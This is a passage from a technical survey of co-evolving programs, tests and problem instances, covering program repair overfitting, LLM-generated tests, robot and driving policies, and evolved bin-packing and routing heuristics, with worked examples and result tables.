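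The function is itself a proxy evaluator. Its predictions are least reliable for gaits unlike any the robot has tried, and a search can drift towards gaits whose mismatch the function underestimates. As with Schmidt and Lipson's predictors, the search can correct this by running some of its current best candidates on the robot and updating the function with the results.

### COvolve: evolving the scenes

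Neither method changes the scenes in which a controller has to work. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) evolves scenes together with controllers, which it calls policies. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 writes both as Python programs. The three simulated tasks were mazes with locked doors and keys in MiniGrid, movement around obstacles on a flat surface, and city driving in the CARLA simulator.

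Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The language model writes several variants of a current policy, and the search keeps the one that does best in the newest scene.
2. The search runs every stored policy in every stored scene, for 100 episodes each, and records the success rates.
3. It calculates a mixture of the policies that makes the lowest success rate in any stored scene as high as possible.
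4. The language model writes several variants of the newest scene, and the search keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

The mixture is a list of probabilities. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy according to those probabilities and uses it throughout. Suppose the search has stored two policies and two scenes:

| | Success in old scene | Success in new scene | Lower of the two |
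|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each policy half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old policy with probability 1/3, new policy with 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If p is the probability of using the old policy, the success rates are 0.4 + 0.6p in the old scene and 0.8 − 0.6p in the new one. The lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. In a game where one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the scene, this mixture is the first player's part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. All four rows average 0.6, so the equilibrium improves only the worst case. The agent gains no new skill from the mixture and still fails 40% of the time in each scene.

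Scenes are scored adversarially, so a scene that no controller can complete would score best. COvolve guards against this with fixed helper functions and other checks. In the mazes, for instance, a search program confirms that a route to the goal exists, taking locked doors and keys into account. These checks rule out impossible scenes but not disengagement. COvolve reduces that risk by making each new scene a variant of the previous one.

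On the stored scenes, the equilibrium mixture kept its performance as the collection grew, while the latest policy often did worse in older scenes. But these same scenes had shaped the policies and the mixture. Moshaiov and Zadok cite a warning from earlier research that measuring progress against past opponents uses the training set as a test set.

Sygkounas and colleagues therefore also tested the policies on three standard MiniGrid levels and in a second CARLA town, none of which the search had used. The table gives success rates averaged over two runs of the whole search, with 100 episodes per run.

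| Unseen scene | Latest policy only | Equal mixture of all policies | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Second town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The perfect scores show that the maze policies work outside the scenes used to select them. The best one in the main run is a general route planner that recalculates its plan at every step, so it probably doesn't depend on a particular layout. But Sygkounas and colleagues say the standard levels are substantially simpler than the evolved ones. The standard levels have at most one locked door and one key, whereas the evolved mazes typically require several keys in sequence. The scores therefore don't show how the policies would do in unfamiliar mazes as hard as those in the search. They also can't show any benefit of the equilibrium over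 the latest policy, which also completes the standard levels every time.

The second town is harder than the first, with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections. The equilibrium mixture did better there than the latest policy by 0.09, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 for the mixture and 0.09 for the latest policy. With only two runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with the mixture, 29% of episodes ended in a collision, a red-light violation or a timeout.

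None of the three strategies used a fixed set of scenes or drew new ones at random. The comparison is therefore about how to keep and combine policies, and can't show how much evolving the scenes reduced overfitting. Sygkounas and colleagues also tried having the language model write policies directly for the hardest scene in each task, without the easier ones that led up to it, but this consistently failed. The easier scenes evidently helped the search find policies for hard ones, which is a different benefit from helping policies perform better in unfamiliar scenes.

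Both towns also run in the same simulator. If CARLA's cars brake better than real ones, a policy that follows the car ahead too closely can succeed in both towns and still cause a crash on a real road.

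## Program repair and code generation: who decides what a new test should expect

Anyone can test a sorting network on any input, because the right output is always the same numbers in order. A driving simulator can likewise show whether a car crashes in a new scene. Most software has no such general check. A unit test, the usual kind of test for a program, pairs an input with the output the program should give, and someone has to know that output. This makes unit tests much harder to evolve than inputs for a sorting network.

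### Repairing a program until its tests pass

Program repair by search starts with a buggy program and a collection of tests, called a test suite, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The search makes altered copies of the program until one passes every test. GenProg, a well-known early system, edits code that runs during the failing tests, either deleting statements or copying in statements from elsewhere in the program. It scores each set of changes, called a patch, by a weighted count of the tests the patched program passes, then recombines and mutates the higher-scoring patches.

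In 2012 GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined all 414 of those patches:

| What the patched program did | Patches |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong output on at least one test in the suite | 304 |
| Passed the suite but was still wrong | 105 |
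| Worked correctly | 5 |

The five correct patches fixed two of the 105 bugs. The 304 patches in the first row were accepted because the scripts that ran the tests often checked a weaker condition than whether the output was correct. For one image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For PHP, the patched version also ran the script that tested it, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

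The 105 patches in the second row had overfitted. Of the 110 patches that actually passed their suites, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. In a typical case, a safety check wrongly rejects a valid input. One test contains that input, but no test contains an input that the check should reject, so the program passes the whole suite once the check is removed. One such patch reopened a known security hole that let attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can do little except delete code. Its patches passed the suites for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correctly fixed three, compared with GenProg's two.

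They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests to expose those, it produced none. This was adversarial co-evolution with people writing the tests. The new tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead the search to correct ones, probably because GenProg's edits can't produce a correct patch for most of these bugs, and because the original program usually fails only one test, so counting passed tests gives almost no credit for partial progress.

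### Measuring the damage with a second suite

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting on six small assignments from an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. They used one suite for the repair and held out the other.

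In one study, GenProg ran 62,240 times on 778 buggy student programs, using all or part of the instructor's test suite. About 26% of the runs found a patch that passed every test provided, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Using more of the instructor's suite reduced overfitting. When a program already passed most of its tests, the patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the difference in overfitting between their fixes and GenProg's was not statistically significant.

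Patches did much worse when GenProg built them with the generated suite and the researchers held out the instructor's suite to evaluate them. One student's program was meant to return the median of three numbers, but returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch removed a correct condition and added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier rule applies.

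| Input | Right answer | Suite | Original program | Patched program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | Generated | no answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | Instructor's | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | Instructor's | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | Instructor's | 6 | 2 |

Only one input in the generated suite, the first in the table, has a second number smaller than its first, and the third number happens to be the correct answer for that input. The patched program therefore passes all six generated tests, one more than the original, but it passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the original.

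### Where overfitted patches stand now

Language models now write most experimental patches. They can draw on far more information about a program's likely purpose than GenProg could, but their patches still overfit. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 real issues from open-source Python projects. Bug reports rarely come with a test, so a language model wrote both a patch and a test from each report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated test and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the hidden tests.

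Ahmed and colleagues then let the models revise patches that had failed the generated test. Another 22 of Claude's patches passed it after revision, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. Even when the models could see the developers' own tests for the issue, 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them broke something else. Both models are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

Hidden tests also miss faults. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such issues. Running all of the projects' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. In another study, strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But stronger tests can also reject good patches. For 53 of the 500 issues, the first version of that study's new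 tests required behavior specific to the developer's fix. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that papers written for software engineers typically distinguish correct patches from overfitted ones, while papers for AI researchers report only how many patches pass the tests. Passing tests, however many there are, can't prove that a patch is correct. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) shows how this limits comparisons between repair methods. When two methods would tie if every patch of unknown quality were wrong, further tests can't show which method is better, because they can only show that more of those patches are wrong. In one such comparison, 34.7 hours of extra testing didn't settle the question, but a 0.8-hour check of the developer's fix did.

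Nafis also looked for patches that exactly copied the developer's fix and so should have passed. On bugs where GPT-4 and another model had both produced such copies, the archived results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's as failures but only 2.5% of the other model's. An evaluator's mistakes can therefore favor one source of candidates over another.

### A new input needs a known answer

The obvious remedy for overfitting is to generate more tests during the search. A computer can easily generate new inputs for a program, but each test also requires the right output. Software engineers call whatever determines that output an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem.

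One option is to run the existing program on the new input and expect the same output from the patched one. In a system Wu and colleagues describe, tests of this kind made patches less likely to break working features in 16 of 19 relevant cases. They helped complete an unfinished fix in only two cases and made the fix worse in two others. If a new input triggers the bug, the existing program's output is wrong, and the new test requires every patch to keep the bug.

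Another option is to check only for behavior that is wrong in any program, such as crashes and memory errors. The tool Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches this way, but adding it to a repair system led to only one more correct repair. A crash check also can't detect that a median program returns 8 instead of 6.

A wrong expected output does more harm than a test that is merely useless, because correct programs fail it. Suppose a population contains six correct programs and four that share a mistake:

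| Test | Programs that pass | Adversarial score | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right expected output, exposes the mistake | the 6 correct ones | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong output that no program gives | none | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong output that the mistake produces | the 4 wrong ones | 6 | 24 |

Adversarial scoring ranks both faulty tests above the good one, and the gap in scores widens as more programs become correct. Informativeness scoring, which earlier worked well in number games, rejects the second test but can't distinguish the first from the third. Both rules treat every failed test as a fault in the program.

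### Using a formal specification

Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao avoided the problem in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from Their Specification* (2007) by starting from a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A specification for the median of three numbers could require that at least two inputs are no larger than the output and at least two are no smaller. For the inputs 6, 2 and 8, only 6 satisfies both conditions.

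A test then needs only an input. The search runs a program on it and checks the output against the specification. Programs score better the more tests they pass and the closer their failing outputs come to meeting the specification, while tests gain credit for inputs on which programs fail. The scoring is adversarial, as with Hillis's parasites, but a program that meets the specification can't fail on an allowed input. Without conditions on inputs, a test could gain credit for an input the program was never meant to handle. In 2008 Arcuri and Yao applied the same idea to repair, starting the search from a faulty program.

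Somebody has to write the specification, and few programs have one. Of the 4,685 Python-related packages that Smith and colleagues counted in the Debian operating system in 2014, only 43 depended on the most popular Python library for writing specifications. A specification can also be incomplete. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns a list of zeros satisfies it, so no evolved input can expose the fault.

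### Programs and tests that score each other

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoEvo*, evolve programs and tests from an ordinary written description of the task, without a specification or any trusted tests. A language model writes ten programs and an initial set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. The two populations then take turns:

1. The model writes ten new programs, either by merging two existing ones or by rewriting one in a different way. Rewriting dominates early in the run and merging later.
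2. CoCoEvo scores all the programs on the current tests and keeps the best ten.
3. The model looks at the existing tests, the best program and the lines of that program that the tests don't reach, and writes more tests.
4. CoCoEvo scores all the tests on the current programs and selects which to keep.

A program's score depends on how many others behave the same way:

program score = √(number of programs that pass exactly the same tests) × number of those tests.

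Li and colleagues took this formula from an earlier method called CodeT. Because correct programs all agree with one another while wrong ones may fail in many different ways, a large group that passes many tests together is more likely to be correct.

Each test gets two scores:

confidence = sum of the scores of the programs that pass it / total number of programs,

discrimination = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

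where p is the share of programs that pass. Discrimination is a form of informativeness scoring, and is highest when half the programs pass. Confidence is meant to keep out wrong expected outputs, since good programs should fail those tests. CoCoEvo keeps every test that no other test dominates on these two scores. From these it drops any test with below-average confidence, because some tests with wrong expected outputs discriminate very well.

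Like predictive scoring, confidence compares a test with another source of judgment. However, it relies on the current programs, whose scores come from the same tests, rather than on a more trusted measurement.

### How wrong programs and wrong tests confirm each other

Suppose the task is to round a number to the nearest whole number, with halves always rounded up. Python's built-in rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 rather than 3. Four of the ten programs are correct, and the other six use the built-in function. The model that wrote those six made the same mistake in two of its five tests.

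| Input and expected output | Is the expected output right? | Programs that pass | Confidence at first | Confidence once all ten programs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 → 2 | yes | all 10 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| 3.5 → 4 | yes | all 10 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| 2.5 → 3 | yes | the 4 correct ones | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4.5 → 4 | no | the 6 wrong ones | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 → 0 | no | the 6 wrong ones | 5.9 | 12.6 |

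Each correct program passes three tests and scores √4 × 3 = 6.0. Each wrong program passes four and scores √6 × 4 = 9.8. Selection favors the wrong programs, which can soon fill all ten places. The two wrong tests then have the highest possible confidence. The only test that could expose the mistake has zero confidence, so CoCoEvo drops it. All ten programs are now wrong but pass every remaining test.

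Filtering tests by confidence would not fix the search even if it happened earlier. If CoCoEvo selected tests while the four correct programs were still present, it would drop 2.5 → 3 because 4.5 → 4 distinguishes between the programs equally well and has higher confidence. It would then drop both wrong tests because their confidence is below average, leaving two easy tests that every program passes.

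A majority of correct programs may not be enough either, because the formula multiplies the number of tests by only the square root of the number of programs. Six correct programs that pass three tests score √6 × 3 = 7.3, while four wrong programs that pass four tests score √4 × 4 = 8.0, so the wrong programs still rank higher.

The method works better when mistakes are unrelated. If the six wrong programs all failed in different ways and passed only the two easy tests, each would score √6 × 2 = 4.9, and the four correct programs would win with 6.0. But CoCoEvo uses one language model to write both the programs and the tests, so the same mistaken interpretation of a task may well appear in both.

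### What CoCoEvo gained

Li and colleagues used 80 problems from programming contests held after March 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Each method could call the model up to 100 times to write or repair code, and then submitted one program per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed the contest site's own tests, which averaged 644 per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by CoCoEvo and three of the nine comparison methods.

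| Model | Pick a generated program at random | Repair programs that fail generated tests (Self-Repair) | Choose by agreement, without evolution (CodeT) | CoCoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.25 | 33.00 | 46.25 | 49.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44.00 | 42.00 | 47.50 | 55.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.00 | 29.25 | 41.25 | 45.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.00 | 60.75 | 72.50 | 76.25 |

Trusting the generated tests did more harm than good, since Self-Repair did worse than random choice with all four models. CoCoEvo had the best result of the ten methods with every model, but with three of the models its lead over CodeT was less than four points, or about three problems out of 80. The averages come from repeating only the final choice of program five times, not the whole search, so they don't show how much the result would vary between searches.

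A further experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B compared ways of choosing the tests:

| How the search chose tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Used the generated tests without evolving them | 51.75% |
| Kept tests that the most programs failed | 37.00% |
| Kept tests that the most programs passed | 51.50% |
| Kept tests with the highest confidence | 51.50% |
| Used both confidence and discrimination | 55.75% |

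Adversarial scoring did worse than not evolving the tests, and worse than picking a program at random. Li and colleagues found that it filled the population with faulty tests. Rewarding agreement alone kept out many faulty tests but did no better than not evolving the tests, probably because the tests most programs pass tend to be easy. Only combining the two improved on tests that didn't evolve, by four points. Most of CoCoEvo's gain over random choice, about eight of the twelve points, came from evolving the programs. The share of correct tests peaked in the second round and then declined slightly, which Li and colleagues think may be because selection let in tests with high discrimination but lower confidence.

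### Borrowing the answer from an accepted program

Programming contests offer a possible way to avoid wrong expected outputs. A researcher can run the test input on a program that the contest site has accepted, and use that program's output instead of the one the model proposes. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* with two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B.

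An initial check confirmed that the models' own expected outputs were unreliable. It covered 114 tasks set aside for the main evaluation and used only inputs on which three accepted programs agreed. The models' expected outputs matched the agreed answer 27.79% and 50.12% of the time.

They then compared three ways of making tests, scoring each set by the share of real faulty submissions it caught. In the first, they asked the model for up to three tests. In the second, they also made six mutated copies of the inputs. In the third, they instead asked the model twice more, to get the same number of candidate tests as in the second. In each case the search used one group of faulty programs to choose at most three tests and a different group to score them. A single accepted program supplied the expected outputs. The researchers ran the other accepted programs on the same inputs only after the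 choice was final, and removed any test on which the accepted programs disagreed.

| Change in faulty programs caught, in percentage points | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation against the first three tests, one accepted program | +11.58 | +12.57 |
| The same comparison after the other programs' check | +2.12 | +2.18 |
| Mutation against asking the model again, after the check | −10.91 | −6.01 |

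Most of the apparent gain from mutation disappeared because many mutated inputs broke the rules of the task. If the input must be a list with at least one number, an empty list has no right answer. The accepted program may return 0 while a faulty one crashes, and the test is then counted as catching a fault. Two reviewers independently judged a sample of 300 inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed. After weighting the sample to represent all such inputs, the researchers estimated that both reviewers would call 94% of them invalid and 4% valid. Arcuri and Yao's specification would have excluded the invalid inputs, since it defines which inputs a program must accept.

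Using even one more accepted program removed most of the false gain. This safeguard is easy to apply in research on old contest problems, but a search for a new program has no accepted solutions to use.

Liang and colleagues also tried telling the model which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught, then asking for better tests, over three rounds. Compared with asking again without this feedback, this lowered the share of faults caught by 6.11 points for Qwen2.5 and raised it by 2.73 points for Qwen3.5. Feedback in the same form, but with the links between tests and faulty programs shuffled, produced almost the same changes, at −6.24 and +3.23 points. The format of the extra rounds therefore seems to explain most of the effect. On another 138 tasks, accurate feedback beat shuffled feedback by 1.99 and 0.28 points, which the researchers consider inconclusive.

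These experiments don't rule out a benefit from longer co-evolution. The mutation method made only one batch of altered tests, using fixed edits regardless of which programs failed, and CoCoEvo's selection is much more elaborate. But asking the model for fresh tests is a form of random resampling, which was also hard to beat in Othello. CoCoEvo's published comparisons don't include a version that replaces its tests with fresh ones every round.

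### Training one model to write and judge code

Correct tests don't guarantee that an improvement will carry over to new problems. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on 311 problems from the MBPP benchmark, whose tests people had checked. The model wrote programs and received a reward for the share of tests they passed. It then also trained on the results by choosing the better of two programs and by repairing failed ones. A comparison model trained only on the test rewards.

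Over six rounds, the combined model's pass rate on its training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%. On 100 other MBPP problems, it went from 63.4% to 63.2%. On HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 problems, it fell from 79.6% to 77.4%. The comparison model reached 81.6% on HumanEval after four rounds but was back at 79.6% after the fifth.

Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that training the same weights to produce both full programs and single-letter judgments pulled the model away from its original way of writing code. The average length of the programs it trained on in the reward phase fell by more than half. The decline on HumanEval was only about four problems in a single training run, and the combined model also received more training updates than the other. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to judge code, because choosing between programs had only a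 twentieth of the weight of repairing them, and nobody checked the judgments against human labels, as some later systems do. However, the score on correct tests rose with no matching gain on new problems, and the researchers could detect this only because both benchmarks came with trusted answers for problems outside the training set.

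## Packing and routing heuristics written by language models

A new software test usually needs someone who knows the right output, but a new packing or routing problem does not, because a computer can check that a solution meets the constraints and then score it. A search can therefore use as many new problem instances as its computing budget allows. The choice of instances still matters a lot, as the first packing rules written by language models show.

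### Rules for filling bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible, all of the same capacity. Items are placed using heuristics, quick methods that usually give a good solution but not always the best one. The standard hand-made heuristic, best-fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. First-fit checks the bins in the order they were opened and uses the first one with enough room.

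FunSearch and the later system EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) represent a packing rule as a function that scores each bin. Each item goes into the bin with the highest score, and an empty bin is always available. The main difference is that EoH has the language model describe each idea in words as well as write the code. EoH also needs much less computation.

Each search took its instances from a single distribution. As Herrmann and Pallez describe in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), FunSearch evolved one rule on 20 instances with bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. It evolved another on five instances with bins of capacity 100, each containing 5,000 items whose sizes followed a single-peaked Weibull distribution with an average of about 40. EoH used the same five instances.

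### Five evolved rules on 12 datasets

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Their main measure was the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. Best-fit ranked first overall, and was best or tied for best on ten of the 12 datasets.

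| Rule | System | Training items | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 | FunSearch | Uniform | Second overall, never the sole winner |
| FS2 | FunSearch | Uniform | Best on one dataset, in the bottom half overall |
| EoC | EoH, code only | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on the one Weibull dataset |
| EoH | EoH | Weibull | Never the best or the worst |
| FSW | FunSearch | Weibull | Last on every dataset |

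FSW averaged 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% for best-fit. But on Weibull instances from its training distribution, with 10,000 items instead of 5,000, it used only 0.37% more bins than the lower bound, while best-fit used 4.00% more. Its five training instances contain 25,000 packing decisions, which was evidently enough for FSW to learn the distribution rather than just memorize the instances. It did badly on the 12 datasets because their distributions differed from the one it was trained on. Even the one Weibull dataset among them used different parameters, and FSW came last there too.

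Performance on the training distribution was also a poor guide to which rule would do better elsewhere. In tests by EoH's developers on their Weibull instances, the full version beat the code-only version, but the code-only version did better across the 12 datasets.

Sim and colleagues then tuned the numbers in the evolved rules, using five new instances from each rule's own training distribution. This raised or lowered the excess on the 12 datasets by at most 2.5%. It made FS1 worse even on uniform instances, raising its excess from 2.47% to 5.16% in one set, which suggests that the tuning overfitted to its five instances. Tuning on the original distribution also could not have shown how a rule would fail on another.

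They also evolved 100 instances for each of nine rules, searching for item orders on which that rule needed fewer bins than all the others. FS2, which had done badly on the 12 datasets, now looked like the best generalist. On instances that other rules had won, it came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time, compared with 12% for best-fit. But all of these instances used item sizes between 20 and 100, the range on which FunSearch had evolved FS2. The search varied the order of the items but not the distribution of their sizes, so it could not expose the weakness FS2 had shown on the other datasets.

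### How fixed numbers tie a rule to its training items

The code of FS1 is a list of conditions on how much space would remain in a bin after the item goes in:

| Space remaining | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin of capacity 150 always has more than 21 units left after receiving an item of at most 100, so its score of 0.99 beats the score of any bin that would have 8 to 21 units left. The rule therefore never leaves a gap of that size. This makes sense for the training items, which were all at least 20 units. A gap of 15 would never be filled, so it is better to wait for an item that fills the bin more closely.

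With smaller items, the same numbers waste space. Suppose 180 items of size 10 arrive. Best-fit puts 15 in each bin and fills 12 bins exactly. FS1 stops at 12 items per bin, because a thirteenth would leave 20 units, and it uses 15 bins. If the capacity is 100,000 and the items are in the thousands, a gap of 21 or less rarely occurs. FS1 then gives almost every bin the same score and takes the first one with room, as first-fit does. This probably partly explains why FS1 did fairly well on the 12 datasets.

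Waiting for a closer fit also works only if enough items remain. Herrmann and Pallez found that FS1 was worse than best-fit on average when an instance had fewer than 90 items, even when the item sizes came from FS1's training distribution.

FSW is much harder to read. For an item of size s and a bin with b units of space, where c is the largest space in any bin, it calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

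It makes this number negative unless the item fits exactly, then subtracts the corresponding number for the previous bin in the list. Multiplying every size and capacity by ten makes the first term ten times as large, leaves the second unchanged and cuts the third to a tenth, so a change of units can change the packing. In the following example, an item of size 20 arrives when two bins of capacity 100 hold 15 and 12 units.

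| Bin | Space before the item | Score | Score with everything ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85 | −30.2 | −130.7 |
| Second | 88 | 2.7 | 39.2 |
| Next empty bin | 100 | 1.3 | 66.3 |

The rule puts the item into the second bin in the original units but opens a new bin for it in the larger units. Best-fit only compares spaces with one another, so its choice doesn't depend on the units.

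Herrmann and Pallez worked out what FSW does by running it beside simpler rules. It puts an item in a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one, then in a bin that would have at least about 20 units left, and otherwise usually opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. They turned the idea behind FS1 and FSW into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. If an item would leave no more than a units in a bin, the rule applies best-fit. Otherwise it uses a bin that would have at least b units left, or opens a new one.

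With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on FS1's own distribution. With a = 1 and b = 21, it used 0.12% fewer than FSW on FSW's. With refitted thresholds, it also beat best-fit and the evolved rules on the other uniform and Weibull distributions tested. The tuning took minutes on a laptop. With fixed thresholds, this rule is as specialized as the evolved ones, but a person can see which two numbers depend on the items and change them.

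### A game between solvers and instance generators

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the failures that Sim and colleagues found as a reason to evolve the instances too. In the paper's system, ASRO (Algorithm Space Response Oracles), a language model writes both solvers, which are heuristics such as bin-scoring functions, and generators, which are programs that produce random instances of a certain kind. A single generator therefore supplies a distribution of tests.

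For a solver s and an instance x, the score is

gap(s, x) = (cost of the solver's solution − reference cost) / reference cost.

The reference is the best possible objective value or an estimate of it. Solvers aim for a small average gap from the reference and generators for a large one, so the game is zero-sum. Because the score is relative to the reference, a generator gets no credit for an instance just because it needs many bins whatever the solver does. In online packing, though, the reference is calculated with every item known in advance, so some of the gap may come from items that no online rule could have foreseen.

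ASRO keeps every solver and generator it adds to its two pools, and each round has four steps:

1. Run every solver on instances from every generator and record the average gaps in a payoff matrix.
2. Calculate the equilibrium mixtures, one of solvers and one of generators, as COvolve does for driving policies and scenes.
3. Search for a new solver with a small average gap against the generator mixture, and for a new generator that produces a large gap against the solver mixture.
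4. Add both to the pools.

The following payoff matrix uses invented gaps, in percent. The pools contain two solvers, A and B, and two generators, one of ordinary items and one of traps. At equilibrium, the generator mixture takes 60% of its instances from the ordinary-item generator and 40% from the trap generator.

| Solver | Ordinary items | Traps | Average against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
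| A, in the pool | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| B, in the pool | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| C, new | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| D, new | 12 | 1 | 7.6 |

ASRO would add C. If the search tested solvers only on the newest generator, which makes traps, it would select D, which no longer packs ordinary items well. The pools thus serve as an archive and make cycling less likely.

Ke and colleagues ran eight rounds with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. In each round, they searched for new programs using EoH's methods, so their main comparison was ordinary EoH on a fixed distribution. The table gives average percentage gaps for bin packing.

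| Test instances | Best-fit | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, the distribution used to train EoH | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Falkenauer T, random order | 12.66 | 12.11 | 7.11 |
| Hard28, random order | 8.45 | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02 | 40.02 | 12.45 |

ASRO did better on every set, including the one from EoH's training distribution. Its largest gain, from 40.02% to 12.45%, was on Hard28, a collection of difficult packing problems. That gain depended on the order of the items, and shrank to about a third of a percentage point when the same items came in random order.

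The order in which items arrive affects how well a packing rule works. Suppose bins hold 10 units and items of size 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7 arrive in that order. Best-fit puts the three small items together and then needs a new bin for each large one, so it uses four bins. A rule that gave each small item its own bin would need only three, but it would waste space if no large items followed. Training on ASRO's generators could adapt solvers to such sequences. One of the evolved generators sorts its items by size and then shuffles and reverses them in short blocks, so the solvers had some exposure to sorted arrivals.

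The prompt for solvers also included an instruction to use ratios instead of fixed thresholds. This instruction addresses the fault in FS1 directly and doesn't require evolving any instances.

The researchers also evolved heuristics for two routing problems. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The vehicle routing problem adds customers with different demands and vehicles with limited capacity. On both problems, ASRO had smaller gaps than EoH on every group of test instances. On the most varied family of vehicle routing instances, ASRO's gap was 13.65%, compared with 25.71% for EoH.

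### Variety and memory as separate causes

ASRO changes several things at once, so Ke and colleagues ran two controls on the traveling salesman problem. The first was ordinary EoH with more varied instances, drawn from a fixed mixture of five layouts such as clusters, grids and rings. The second was self-play without memory, in which solvers and generators still competed but each side kept only its latest program. The table gives average percentage gaps on TSPLIB, a standard library of instances, and on cities placed uniformly at random.

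| Method | Up to 200 cities | 201 to 500 | 501 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Uniform cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, uniform cities | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| EoH, five layouts | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
| Self-play without memory | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| ASRO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |

On the four TSPLIB groups, the fixed mixture of layouts achieved between 39% and 82% of ASRO's improvement over EoH. Much of the benefit therefore came from varying the instances, which a person can do without evolving them. Self-play achieved between 51% and 87% of that improvement.

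ASRO's remaining lead is more convincing for the largest instances, where it is 0.84 percentage points, than for those with 501 to 1,000 cities. In the smaller group, ASRO's gap was 1.43% in the main experiment and 1.73% here. That 0.30-point difference between two results for the same method is as large as its lead over the five layouts in this group.

When ASRO and ordinary EoH each had 2,200 seconds of computing time, ASRO still did better on every group, but its gaps in the two largest groups were 2.42% and 3.99%. Both are worse than those obtained with the five layouts in the first comparison. Ke and colleagues did not include the five layouts in the timed test, so we don't know whether ASRO would beat a varied fixed source given the same computing time.

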